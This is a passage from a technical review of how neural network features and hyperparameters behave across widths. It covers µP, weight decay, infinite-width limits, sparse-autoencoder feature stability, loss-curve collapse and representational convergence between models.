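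Experiments have tested fully connected networks up to width 16,384 and language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With SGD and cross-entropy, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√N, where N is the width. In the infinite-width limit with this scaling, hidden layers change by an amount independent of width, but the first layer's features move only by about 1/N. The logits are four times larger at width 4,096 than at width 256, which could make wide networks overconfident. Feature learning in the hidden layers is therefore not unique to µP, although µP also trains the first layer and keeps the outputs bounded.

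The same paper examines Everett and colleagues' (2024) recommendation to combine standard initialization with µP's learning rates for each layer, which gave the best overall results with Adam in their extensive experiments on transformers. This combination differs from µP only in starting with larger output weights. The best learning rate transferred well across widths on language data, but it fell as the width grew on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper still recommends µP learning rates over a single rate for all layers, but it does not fully explain why transfer fails on images.

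In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, researchers tested which parts of µP matter. They trained transformers of widths 128 to 2,048 for 10,000 steps with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Their versions of µP and standard parametrization differed in the learning rate of the embedding layer, the learning rate of the normalization layers, the size of the initial output weights, and the scaling of attention. They tried all 16 combinations of these four choices.

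The embedding learning rate accounted for most of the difference between standard parametrization and µP. The embedding layer looks up one vector for each token instead of summing over N neurons, so its learning rate does not need to shrink with width. In standard parametrization it shrank as 1/N anyway, so it was 16 times lower at width 2,048 than at width 128. Training became unstable, and a smooth formula predicted the losses about three times less accurately than under µP. Correcting this one learning rate made standard parametrization match µP in loss predictability, robustness to a slightly wrong learning rate, and estimated loss at infinite width. Each configuration was run with only one seed.

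This weakens the case for using every µP rule, but not the reasoning behind µP. The standard version in this experiment already scaled the learning rate of the hidden weights as 1/N, which is the µP rule for Adam, and the correction it lacked was another µP rule. *Tensor Programs V* had made the same diagnosis four years earlier, explaining that a single learning rate low enough to keep a wide model's logits stable would barely train its word embeddings.

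### Weight decay and the later stages of training

A more serious challenge comes from *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025), which argues that after the first part of training, learning rate transfer depends mostly on weight decay.

At each step, AdamW changes every weight by roughly η and also multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. After a while, growth and shrinkage balance, and the size of an update relative to the weights settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ). When a model becomes 16 times as wide, µP divides η by 16. What happens to the relative updates then depends on λ, as this example with a base learning rate of 0.016 shows:

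| Model | η | λ | ηλ | Relative update late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.016 | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 1 |
| 16 times wider, default decay | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1/4 |
| 16 times wider, independent decay | 0.001 | 1.6 | 0.0016 | 1 |

According to µP theory, the relative updates should shrink to a quarter, as they do with default decay. But when Kosson and colleagues trained Llama-style models with up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well only with independent decay, which undoes the reduction. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) had already found that the best learning rate did not transfer with default decay, but with independent decay, the best combination of learning rate and decay appeared to transfer.

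The theory fails here because it assumes that weight updates stay closely aligned with a layer's inputs, while the weights align with those inputs only by chance. Under that assumption, the effect of a given relative update grows with layer width N as √N, and µP compensates for this growth. In the Llama-style models, the extra effect of width disappeared soon after training began.

One reason is the batch size. If a batch contains one example, the update to a neuron points along that example's input. In a batch of B unrelated examples, the update's effect on each input also includes interference from the other examples. The ratio of this interference to the input's own contribution is about √(B/N), where N is the width. With the batches of about a million tokens that Kosson and colleagues used, the ratio is about 23 at width 2,048. The infinite-width theorems keep the batch size fixed while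 N goes to infinity, so the ratio goes to zero.

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* found that alignment hardly depended on width, even after 2,000 batches. This seems to contradict Kosson and colleagues, but both results can be correct because the two papers measure alignment differently. The first compares the effect of the accumulated updates with their largest singular value, whereas Kosson and colleagues compare the effect of a single update with its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an update has 100 equally strong directions, its Frobenius norm is ten times its largest singular value, so an input along one of those directions has an alignment of 1 by the first measure and 0.1 by the second. The second measure is closer to what the learning rate controls, because Adam sets the size of the individual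 entries.

Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP with independent weight decay mainly acts as a warmup, a period of smaller updates at the start of training. They got similar transfer without the µP scaling by raising the learning rate exponentially from a low starting value. µP was slightly more stable at high learning rates, and a longer linear warmup did not work as well as the exponential one. They still consider µP with independent weight decay a valid and practical method.

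Weight decay does not fully explain transfer either. In the experiments with 16 combinations, it could not fix unstable parametrizations, and some stable ones transferred well without it. When the researchers instead trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, stronger decay made transfer more fragile, and they did not find a decay rule that fully fixed this.

If Kosson and colleagues are right, hyperparameter transfer works because representations change at the same relative speed at every width. This is a weaker condition than learning the same features, since the representations of two networks can change equally fast in different directions.

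### Tests on larger models

µTransfer did worse in the most direct large-scale comparison. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One version of each model used settings transferred from a 2-billion-parameter proxy using an extended form of µP. The other used a single learning rate from a formula fitted to smaller models. The fitted rate gave clearly better results at both sizes on MMLU and CMMLU, multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese.

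The transferred settings relied on rules for weight decay and training length as well as width, and for the 12-billion-parameter model also on a rule for depth, so any of these could have caused the failure. In the fitted formula, doubling the data lowers the best learning rate by about 22% for a model of the same size, an effect the original µP theory does not cover.

Zhou and colleagues also found that tuning separate learning rates for the embedding, output, routing and hidden weights brought almost no improvement. This is compatible with the other study's finding that the embedding rate matters, because its main effect there was to make results more predictable from one width to the next. Standard parametrization and µP reached similar losses in that study when the learning rate was well tuned at each width.

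µP also needs new rules when the architecture changes. Before training a flow-based language model with 1.7 billion parameters, the team behind *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) tried an extension of µP on a 400-million-parameter version. The baseline without any width or depth rules did best. However, the model had layers that no transfer theory covers, and the team had to guess how to treat them. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, derived the missing rules for grouped-query attention, a common design in which several attention heads share some of their weights. With these rules, the learning rate transferred across different amounts of sharing.

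### Which large models used µP

Kosson and colleagues list Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the openly documented language models trained with µP or a variant. For leading commercial models the evidence is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest µP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, which OpenAI staff co-wrote. Kosson and colleagues think that some commercial models probably use similar scaling. But outsiders do not know each layer's learning rate and initial weights, the weight-decay rule or the sizes of any proxy models, so they cannot tell how closely a model followed µP.

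Even confirmation that a model family was trained with µP would be only modest evidence about its features. This would make it more plausible that features in the small and large models moved by similar amounts, at least early in training. But developers choose µP to reduce tuning and judge it by the loss. The same learning rate can work at both sizes because the features match, because the models share a few steep directions, or because weight decay equalizes the speed of learning, and one cannot tell which from the loss alone.

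## Whether matching kernels imply matching individual features

Interpretability researchers usually want to know what individual neurons or directions represent, which a kernel does not show directly. Two networks can agree in four ways, listed here in rough order of strength:

- They make the same predictions.
- They have the same kernels.
- They have the same distribution of neurons, so each type of neuron makes up the same share of a layer in both.
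- They have the same nameable features, so a method that looks for meaningful features, such as one that responds to legal citations, returns the same list for both.

Yao, Li and Liu argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes count as leaving the representation the same. Activations that differ by a rotation count as the same representation in a claim about kernels, but not in a claim about the distribution of neurons, where only differences in the neurons' order and number are ignored.

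### Rotating two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to cats and one that responds to cars. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, original layer | 2 | 0 |
| Car, original layer | 0 | 2 |
| Cat, rotated layer | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Car, rotated layer | −1.41 | 1.41 |

The rotation leaves the kernel unchanged, but neuron 2 now responds equally to cats and cars, and neuron 1's responses to them have opposite signs. If the weights into the next layer rotate too, the predictions also stay the same.

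Some parts of a transformer have even more of this freedom. An attention head uses only the inner products between its query and key vectors, so doubling every query and halving every key changes nothing. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix also changes nothing if the keys are multiplied by its inverse transpose. A single coordinate of a query therefore has no meaning of its own. Rotary position embeddings reduce this freedom but don't remove it.

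*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) introduces a measure that detects rotations. It represents each neuron by its activations on all inputs and pairs the neurons of two layers to minimize the total distance between pairs. For the two layers above, the root-mean-square distance between paired neurons is 1.53, although their CKA is 1. The measure also works for layers of unequal width, because it can match one neuron partially to several others.

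### Why the training recipe fixes the population

Two wide networks that share a training recipe should still have the same distribution of neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so a layer and its rotated copy train differently. With ReLU, the rotated layer above is impossible because it contains an activation of −1.41, and ReLU outputs are never negative.

In Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory, the random process that generates the neurons depends on the kernels throughout training. The neurons' agreement therefore follows from the networks' shared training procedure, not from their final kernels alone. The theory would not guarantee matching neurons in two networks trained with different optimizers, even if their kernels were equal.

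*Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) extends the one-hidden-layer result of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos to a regime in which the noise of stochastic gradient descent remains at infinite width. Each neuron's weights then evolve randomly during training even when their starting values are known, but the neurons are still independent draws from one distribution. For deep networks, in the limit that *A mean-field limit for certain deep neural networks* (2019) studies, individual weights stay dependent on one another, and only separate paths of weights through the network become independent.

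How much information the distribution of preactivations adds to the kernel depends on the distribution's shape. If the preactivations are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, as in the linear network from the gradient-step example, their inner products already determine the whole distribution. Rotating a wide layer then produces another typical sample from the same distribution, so the layer has no distinct types of neuron. The matching preactivation histograms of Vyas and colleagues don't settle whether individual features match, because a histogram doesn't show which inputs each neuron responds to.

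### Two samples of one population

At finite width, each network holds its own sample of the shared population. For a type that makes up 1 in 1,000 neurons, independent sampling gives:

| | Width 500 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of such neurons | 0.5 | 10 |
| Chance that a network has none | 61% | 0.005% |
| Chance that exactly one of two seeds has any | 48% | 0.009% |

Failing to find this type in the narrow network is therefore weak evidence that the wide one lacks it. A single network needs a width of about 4,600 to have a 99% chance of containing at least one neuron of this type. Searching ten width-500 networks trained from different seeds gives about the same chance. When a width-500 network does contain one such neuron, the type makes up 0.2% of the layer, twice its expected share.

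This calculation assumes that the neurons are independent, which holds exactly only in the infinite-width limit. If a narrow network is missing a useful type, the resulting error could push other neurons towards that role, so the true chance of missing it may be lower than 61%. This effect would be weak if the type contributes little to the output. Finite-width bias can also change how common a type is, and searching more seeds wouldn't correct that.

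One also shouldn't expect every neuron to have a close counterpart in the other network. Suppose 30 yes-or-no properties describe a neuron and all combinations are equally common. There are then about a billion types of neuron, so two layers of width 10,000 will have almost none in common. But an average over 10,000 neurons has a sampling error of only about 1% of the spread between neurons. In the comments on *Mean field sequence*, a series of posts about mean-field theory for interpretability, the author Dmitry similarly says that sampling a D-dimensional population densely might take a number of neurons exponential in D, whereas the outputs are accurate to about log(N)/√N on almost all inputs. Predictions and kernels can therefore agree at widths where many individual neurons have no match.

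Low rates of neuron matching are thus compatible with the limit theory. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that activate on the same inputs in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. It treats a change of seed as the smallest possible change, which indicates how much similarity to expect after larger changes, such as a different model size. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), the 2024 paper found such neurons, and they correspond to interpretable features. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them difficult to match.

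### Neurons trained against a fixed background

In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren tested the idea of a shared population in a toy network with one wide hidden layer, a bounded activation function, two inputs and unlimited training data. Each neuron has just two incoming weights, so one can plot it as a point in the plane. After ordinary training, the points formed a clover-leaf shape.

The researchers then froze this network and used it as a background for 2,048 new neurons. They trained each new neuron separately, on the difference between the target and the frozen network's output, so the new neurons could not influence one another. Plotted together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and combining them into one network gave a similar loss. When the researchers used the wrong background, from a network closer to the lazy regime, the new neurons did not line up with it.

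The experiment supports the claim about the distribution of neurons itself, although only in a small example. Comparing kernels could not have shown this, because a random rotation of the 2,048 neurons would leave the inner products of their preactivations unchanged but blur the clover leaf into a roughly Gaussian cloud. Dmitry and Lauren judged the match between the clouds by eye and did not compare several widths. They also note that networks with one hidden layer are a special case, because their neurons are particularly simple to describe.

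### The neurons that learn modular addition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated a distribution of neurons instead of observing it. They consider networks with one hidden layer that train with noisy gradient descent until the weights reach a statistical equilibrium. Under mean-field scaling, the neurons become independent. For a network with a single output, the probability that a neuron has incoming weights w is proportional to exp(−S(w)), with

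S(w) = |w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/2N) [Σₓ t(x) φ(w·x)]²

The first term makes large weights unlikely. The constants σ_w² and σ_a² set the scale of the incoming and outgoing weights. The second term favours neurons whose activations correlate with t(x), the network's remaining error on training input x divided by the noise variance σ². Other neurons enter only through t, much as the frozen background does in the clover-leaf experiment.

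One of their tasks was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Networks can learn to do this with cosine waves. Suppose a neuron adds cos(2πkn/P) and cos(2πkm/P), where n and m are the two inputs, P is the size of the clock and k is a frequency. If its activation function squares the sum, the result includes the term cos(2πk(n + m)/P), which depends only on n + m. The output layer combines many such waves, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the result as a majority vote. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) recounts how earlier researchers took apart a small transformer and found a related method, also based on waves and trigonometric identities.

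In the analysis of Rubin and colleagues, these waves follow from the distribution of neurons. They worked through the case P = 401 at width 1,000, gradually lowering the training noise σ²:

| Noise variance σ² | Weights at a given frequency |
|---|---|
| above about 0.227 | near zero in almost all neurons |
| about 0.175 to 0.227 | near zero in some neurons, a strong wave in others |
| below about 0.175 | a strong wave in almost all neurons |

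The error fell by about 30% across the middle range. The researchers see this abrupt change as the equilibrium version of grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize after a long period of poor test performance.

Before the transition, neurons with a strong wave are exponentially rare in P. If S is 8 higher for such neurons than for the rest, they make up roughly 1 in 3,000, so a network of width 1,000 would probably have none. The theory also does not determine the phase of each wave. One neuron's wave may peak at n = 0 and another's at n = 150, and the phases in a particular network depend on the seed.

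The detailed test of this analysis used a different task from modular addition, although Dmitry and Lauren describe the analysis as experimentally verified to extremely high precision. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks on a cubic function of one direction in the input, starting from a width of 700, 150 input dimensions and 3,000 examples. They counted how many neurons had each degree of alignment with that direction. As they increased the width, input dimension and amount of data together, the counts matched the theory for increasingly rare degrees of alignment. For modular addition, they solved the equations numerically, and the solution was consistent with experiments by Gromov (2023). They chose an unusual penalty on the weights so that the frequencies would separate in the calculation, but a more natural penalty gave qualitatively similar results.

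In modular addition at infinite width, all 400 nonzero frequencies that make up the target have exactly the same eigenvalue in the network's kernel. The kernel therefore determines the space spanned by the waves at these frequencies, but it does not distinguish single waves from mixtures of them. The distribution of neurons does, because it separates neurons with a strong wave at one frequency from those without it.

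PIRAMID, a research group that applies statistical physics to interpretability, has found this kind of agreement between kernels and features in finite networks. In small networks trained on modular addition, the leading eigenspaces of the neural tangent kernel aligned with the waves that the networks use. Removing the corresponding directions from the weights hurt accuracy far more than removing an equal number of random ones. In the language model Gemma-3-270M, eigendirections of the kernel matched known grammatical features better than the main directions of variation in the activations did. If nameable features often correspond to kernel eigenfunctions with distinct eigenvalues, matching kernels would be good evidence for matching features, but nobody has shown that most features in language models correspond to such eigenfunctions.

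### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, so many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. Researchers treat each dictionary vector as one feature and infer its meaning from the texts that activate it.

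Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They paired up the features of the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of features were shared. For the smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder, 42% were. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one of them.

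Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted where it would activate. Its closest available match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Every comparison used the same language model with exactly the same activations, so the tool caused all of the disagreement. These results therefore do not show that networks learn different features.

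In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 to study what varies between dictionaries. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns, like punctuation or pieces of words.

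Although the unstable features rarely reappeared individually, together they spanned nearly the same subspace in every dictionary. A synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues shows how this can happen. They built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two different directions in a plane span all of it, so many dictionaries can describe the same activations about equally well. This ambiguity resembles the rotation of two neurons, but it comes from the method used to describe the network. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

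The type of dictionary also matters. In the GPT-2 experiments, TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, were less stable than the alternatives:

| Dictionary | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% | 89% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3% | 88% |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |

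With TopK, about 8% of features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. The stable features reflect something GPT-2 has learned, because very few features were stable when the researchers repeated the procedure on an untrained copy. Automatic descriptions of the untrained model's features could still score well, so a convincing description is not enough to show that a feature is real.

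### Comparing features across widths

No published study appears to compare sparse-autoencoder features, or the responses of individual neurons, between µP networks of different widths. *LpWM* (2026) has a similar set-up, using µP to vary the latent dimension of a world model (a network that learns to predict how its surroundings change) from 384 to 4,096. But it does this to compare performance without badly tuned learning rates distorting the results, not to match features.

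*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compares models of different widths, though not µP networks. The researchers used six simple statistics, such as how often a feature activates, to predict whether the feature would reappear in another dictionary for the same model. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70m (width 512) worked almost as well on Pythia-410m (width 1,024) as one fitted on Pythia-410m itself. Features that reappear thus have similar statistics in both models, but this doesn't mean that the models contain the same features. Features close to many others were the most likely to reappear, although the researchers had expected isolated features to reappear more often.

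A comparison across widths would have to account for differences between dictionaries trained on the same network. If two such dictionaries share 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between dictionaries from networks of widths 512 and 4,096 would be compatible with the two networks having identical features. Researchers would need to train several dictionaries on each network to measure this baseline overlap.

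Dictionary vectors from layers of different widths also have different numbers of entries, so cosine similarity cannot compare them directly. One could instead check whether two features activate on the same tokens. This seems workable because Lim and colleagues found that matched features within one model had a median correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

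The theory offers little guidance on what such a study would find in language models. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025), which develops the mean-field approach behind the clover-leaf experiment, leaves transformers and superposition to future work. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. PIRAMID cites results suggesting that a layer of width N can compute with about N² rarely active features, ignoring logarithmic factors. That would be about a million features at width 1,024 and 17 million at width 4,096. A wide model could therefore have features that a narrow one has no room for, even if the two otherwise learn the same features.

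## What the evidence predicts for frontier-scale models

The width sweeps described earlier support an optimistic prediction for frontier models. Loss curves nearly matched once width reached between about 128 and 4,000, depending on the task, and GPT-3 already had a width of 12,288 in 2020. Wider networks also stay on the common curve for more training steps. If both trends continue, a frontier model should follow its infinite-width limit for a long time, and so should a somewhat narrower model trained with the same recipe. Researchers could then study the narrower model and expect similar findings in the larger one.

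Vyas and colleagues suggest that infinite-width feature-learning networks may help explain in-context learning and induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. They also note that kernels and attention matrices keep the same qualitative structure across widths even after the losses begin to differ.

But their conclusion also contains the main objection. They showed consistency with training time "held fixed". They make no claim about limits in which width and training time grow together, and developers of frontier models increase both.

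### Tokens per unit of width

In a transformer of fixed depth and width N, the number of parameters grows as N². If the training data grows in proportion to the parameters, the number of tokens per unit of width grows as N. In the infinite-width theorems, the data stays fixed as the width grows, so this ratio falls to zero.

In their theory, Lauditi and colleagues write the ratio as Bt/N, for t steps of B examples each at width N, and can calculate its effects in deep linear networks. They call the fixed-data limit "overly optimistic" about performance when the data is large compared with the model. Their own solvable limit keeps the ratio constant, but it grows without bound as width increases at a constant number of tokens per parameter.

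The table compares the Wikitext-103 transformers with two large models, GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, using the sizes that OpenAI published in 2020 and Meta published in 2024. The parameter count for the Wikitext-103 model leaves out the embeddings.

| Model | Width | Layers | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per unit of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 transformer | 4,000 | 4 | 103 million | 0.13 | 26,000 |
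| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 96 | 300 billion | 1.7 | 24 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 126 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 950 million |

GPT-3 trained on about 950 times as many tokens per unit of width as the Wikitext-103 model, and Llama 3.1 on about 37,000 times as many. For GPT-3, greater width accounts for only a factor of 3, greater depth for a factor of 24, and more tokens per parameter for a factor of 13.

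These numbers show that large models train far outside the conditions in which Vyas and colleagues measured agreement, but they are not an error bound and don't mean that GPT-3 is 950 times further from its limit. The Wikitext-103 and GPT-3 runs look similar when counted in optimizer steps. With batches of 32 sequences, one pass through Wikitext-103 takes about 92,000 steps at a sequence length of 35 and 25,000 at a length of 128. GPT-3 took roughly 94,000 steps, because its batches held about 3.2 million tokens. Training on more tokens also doesn't always move a network further from its limit. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's linear network for online training, for example, the variance between seeds did not depend on the number of examples seen.

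A wider model ends training closer to the limit if the time it can follow the limit grows faster with width than its training time. In the fixed-feature model of scaling laws described earlier, a network of width N leaves the common curve after a time proportional to N^b, where b measures how quickly successive features become harder to learn. With a constant batch size and constant tokens per parameter, the number of training steps grows as N².

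A wider network can follow the limit for more steps but for a smaller share of its training. For example, if b = 1.25 and a small network leaves the limit's curve just as its training ends, a network 12 times as wide stays on the curve for about 22 times as many steps. But it trains for 144 times as many, so it leaves the curve after about 15% of its run. If b were greater than 2, it would stay on the curve to the end. This model has no feature learning, and nobody has measured the corresponding exponent for frontier models.

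### What a joint limit can change

Li's *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit* describes compute as proportional to width² × depth × batch size × number of steps. A full theory of scaling would let all four grow. This is technically difficult, so most theory lets only width and depth grow and keeps the data and training finite.

Agreement between seeds can disappear when depth grows along with width. In an untrained linear network with L layers of width N and no residual connections, noise builds up across the layers and gives the logarithm of the kernel a variance of about 2L/N. At fixed depth, this variance falls to zero as the network widens. But if depth stays at half the width, the variance remains about 1 however large the network becomes, and one seed's kernel can easily be three times as large as another's.

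Large transformers are much wider than they are deep, so the effect should be smaller for them. With GPT-3's depth and width, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 12%, though residual connections change the calculation. Li and collaborators calculated one training step in this limit and found that the feature kernel still changes, and their preliminary experiments showed hyperparameter transfer. A scaling rule can therefore allow both feature learning and hyperparameter transfer without making the kernels the same for every seed.

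### Loss curves that match after rescaling

A joint limit of width and training time could have its own regularities. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found one in the loss. They used µP and Adam to train three-block transformers with widths from 768 to 2,048 and about 10 to 80 million parameters. The models predicted the next token in small CIFAR-5m images or chess game records.

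Each model trained on its compute-optimal number of tokens, the number that gives the lowest loss for the compute spent. Larger models therefore trained on more tokens. In the chess experiments, the number of tokens grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, with an exponent of 1.02.

To compare the models, Qiu and colleagues measured time as a fraction x of each training run. They then subtracted L₀, the estimated loss that no model could remove, and divided by what remained at the end:

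ℓ(x) = (loss at x − L₀) / (final loss − L₀)

Suppose a small model has a remaining loss of 0.6 halfway through training and 0.4 at the end, while a large one has 0.3 and 0.2. Both have ℓ = 1.5 at the halfway point.

The rescaled curves nearly coincided. With a constant learning rate, they differed across model sizes about as much as a single model's loss differed across seeds. When the learning rate decayed to zero, they differed less than that, in some cases throughout the second half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. It is possible because dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels much of the noise the run had already accumulated, and a low learning rate adds little new noise.

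The curves no longer matched under bad scaling choices. In seven-layer fully connected networks, using one learning rate for all widths instead of µP separated the curves, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost the same. For chess, raising the training-length exponent from 1.02 to 1.2 also separated them.

A simple formula explains the collapse at a constant learning rate. Suppose that a model with p parameters has, after t tokens and in suitable units, the loss

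L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

Compute is proportional to tp. Minimizing the loss at fixed compute gives μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), so the two terms keep the constant ratio r = ν/μ at the end of training. The rescaled curve is then

ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

which doesn't depend on p.

The same formula implies that, under compute-optimal training, the gap between a model's loss and that of an infinitely large model shrinks as the model grows but stays a constant share of the reducible loss. The term p^(−ν) is the loss due to finite size. At the end of training, it makes up μ/(μ + ν) of the reducible loss, or half if the two exponents are equal. In that case, an infinitely large model trained on the same tokens would have half the reducible loss of the finite model, whether the finite model has ten million parameters or ten billion.

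Qiu and colleagues regard the collapse as evidence that a joint limit exists and that, unlike the fixed-time limit, it stays consistent throughout training. The evidence is good for the loss, although the models were small. The ratio of gradient noise to remaining loss also depended mainly on the fraction of training completed, not on model size, and deeper transformers had similar loss curves. Qiu and colleagues did not compare individual predictions or hidden layers, and two models can follow the same rescaled curve while learning different features. A direct test would compare the feature kernels of small and large models at the same fraction of compute-optimal training.

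### More features than dimensions

Training on more data lengthens the run and also exposes a model to rarer words, facts and patterns, which may outnumber its dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied how the loss depends on width in that case.

Their toy model has n possible features, and each example contains a few of them. The model compresses each example into m dimensions, with m much smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it. Each feature has its own direction in the m-dimensional space. The researchers could make the model either ignore rare features or represent all n features by changing the weight decay. Some of the values they used were negative, which pushes the feature vectors towards length 1.

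When the model represents only about the m most common features, its loss comes from the ones it leaves out. If the frequency of the k-th feature falls as k^(−a), with a greater than 1, the loss falls as m^(−(a−1)) and so depends on the data. When the model represents all the features, they interfere with each other instead. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, at least one pair must have a squared inner product of

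(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

or more. This is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. For 50,000 vectors, it is 0.0013 at width 768 and 0.00006 at width 12,288. In the toy model, the loss from this interference fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. It fell faster only when the frequencies were very uneven.

An infinite-width limit with fixed data misses this effect. If the data contains 50,000 features, a network wider than 50,000 can give each one a direction perpendicular to the others, and the bound above falls to zero. But if the number of features in the data keeps growing faster than the width, the model never becomes wide enough for this, and its representation continues to depend on which features it favours and how it packs the others.

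Liu and colleagues found signs of this packing in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the output layer, which holds one vector per token. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depended on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04).

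The expansion around the infinite-width limit would also give an exponent near 1, but there the 1/N comes from averaging over neurons while the data stays fixed. We therefore cannot tell from the loss of released models which mechanism is responsible. Depth also increases with width in these model families, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory omits the loss from processing in the transformer layers.

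The toy model suggests that agreement on individual features depends on their frequency. At width m, about m²/2 features can have nearly perpendicular directions, while the rest overlap more. That gives about 295,000 features at width 768 and 75 million at width 12,288. A common feature could be clear in both models, while a rare one might be clear only in the wide model. The reshaping of entire weight spectra in language models, described earlier, is another reason not to expect the simple pattern from CIFAR-10 to carry over unchanged.

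### Similarity between released models

Released models provide evidence at much larger scales, though not under controlled conditions. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they differ in architecture, training data and type of input. For their main evidence, they compared vision models with language models on images and their captions. They found each image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model, then counted how many of those neighbours' captions were also nearest neighbours of the image's own caption in the language model. This overlap grew with the language model's performance.

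Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,024 image–caption pairs, with 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. They used the shuffling method described earlier to correct for width, because CKA's chance level rises with width. They also used it to correct for depth. Huh and colleagues had compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score is larger even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated this search after each shuffle.

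| Measure | Correlation with language performance, original | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another comparison of overall geometry | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The neighbour overlap hardly changed because its chance level is only about 1% here (10 out of 1,023) and does not depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. They found the same pattern when comparing language models with video models.

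Two follow-up studies disagree about how far the convergence extends. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the earlier comparison confused whether a measure covers nearby inputs or all of them with whether it uses exact distances. They added a measure based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. They conclude that the convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods, because the share of links that two models had in common also grew with capability after correction. The trend weakened when they also required the lengths of the links to match. At their strictest settings, a shared link counted for almost nothing if its length differed by even 10% between the two models.

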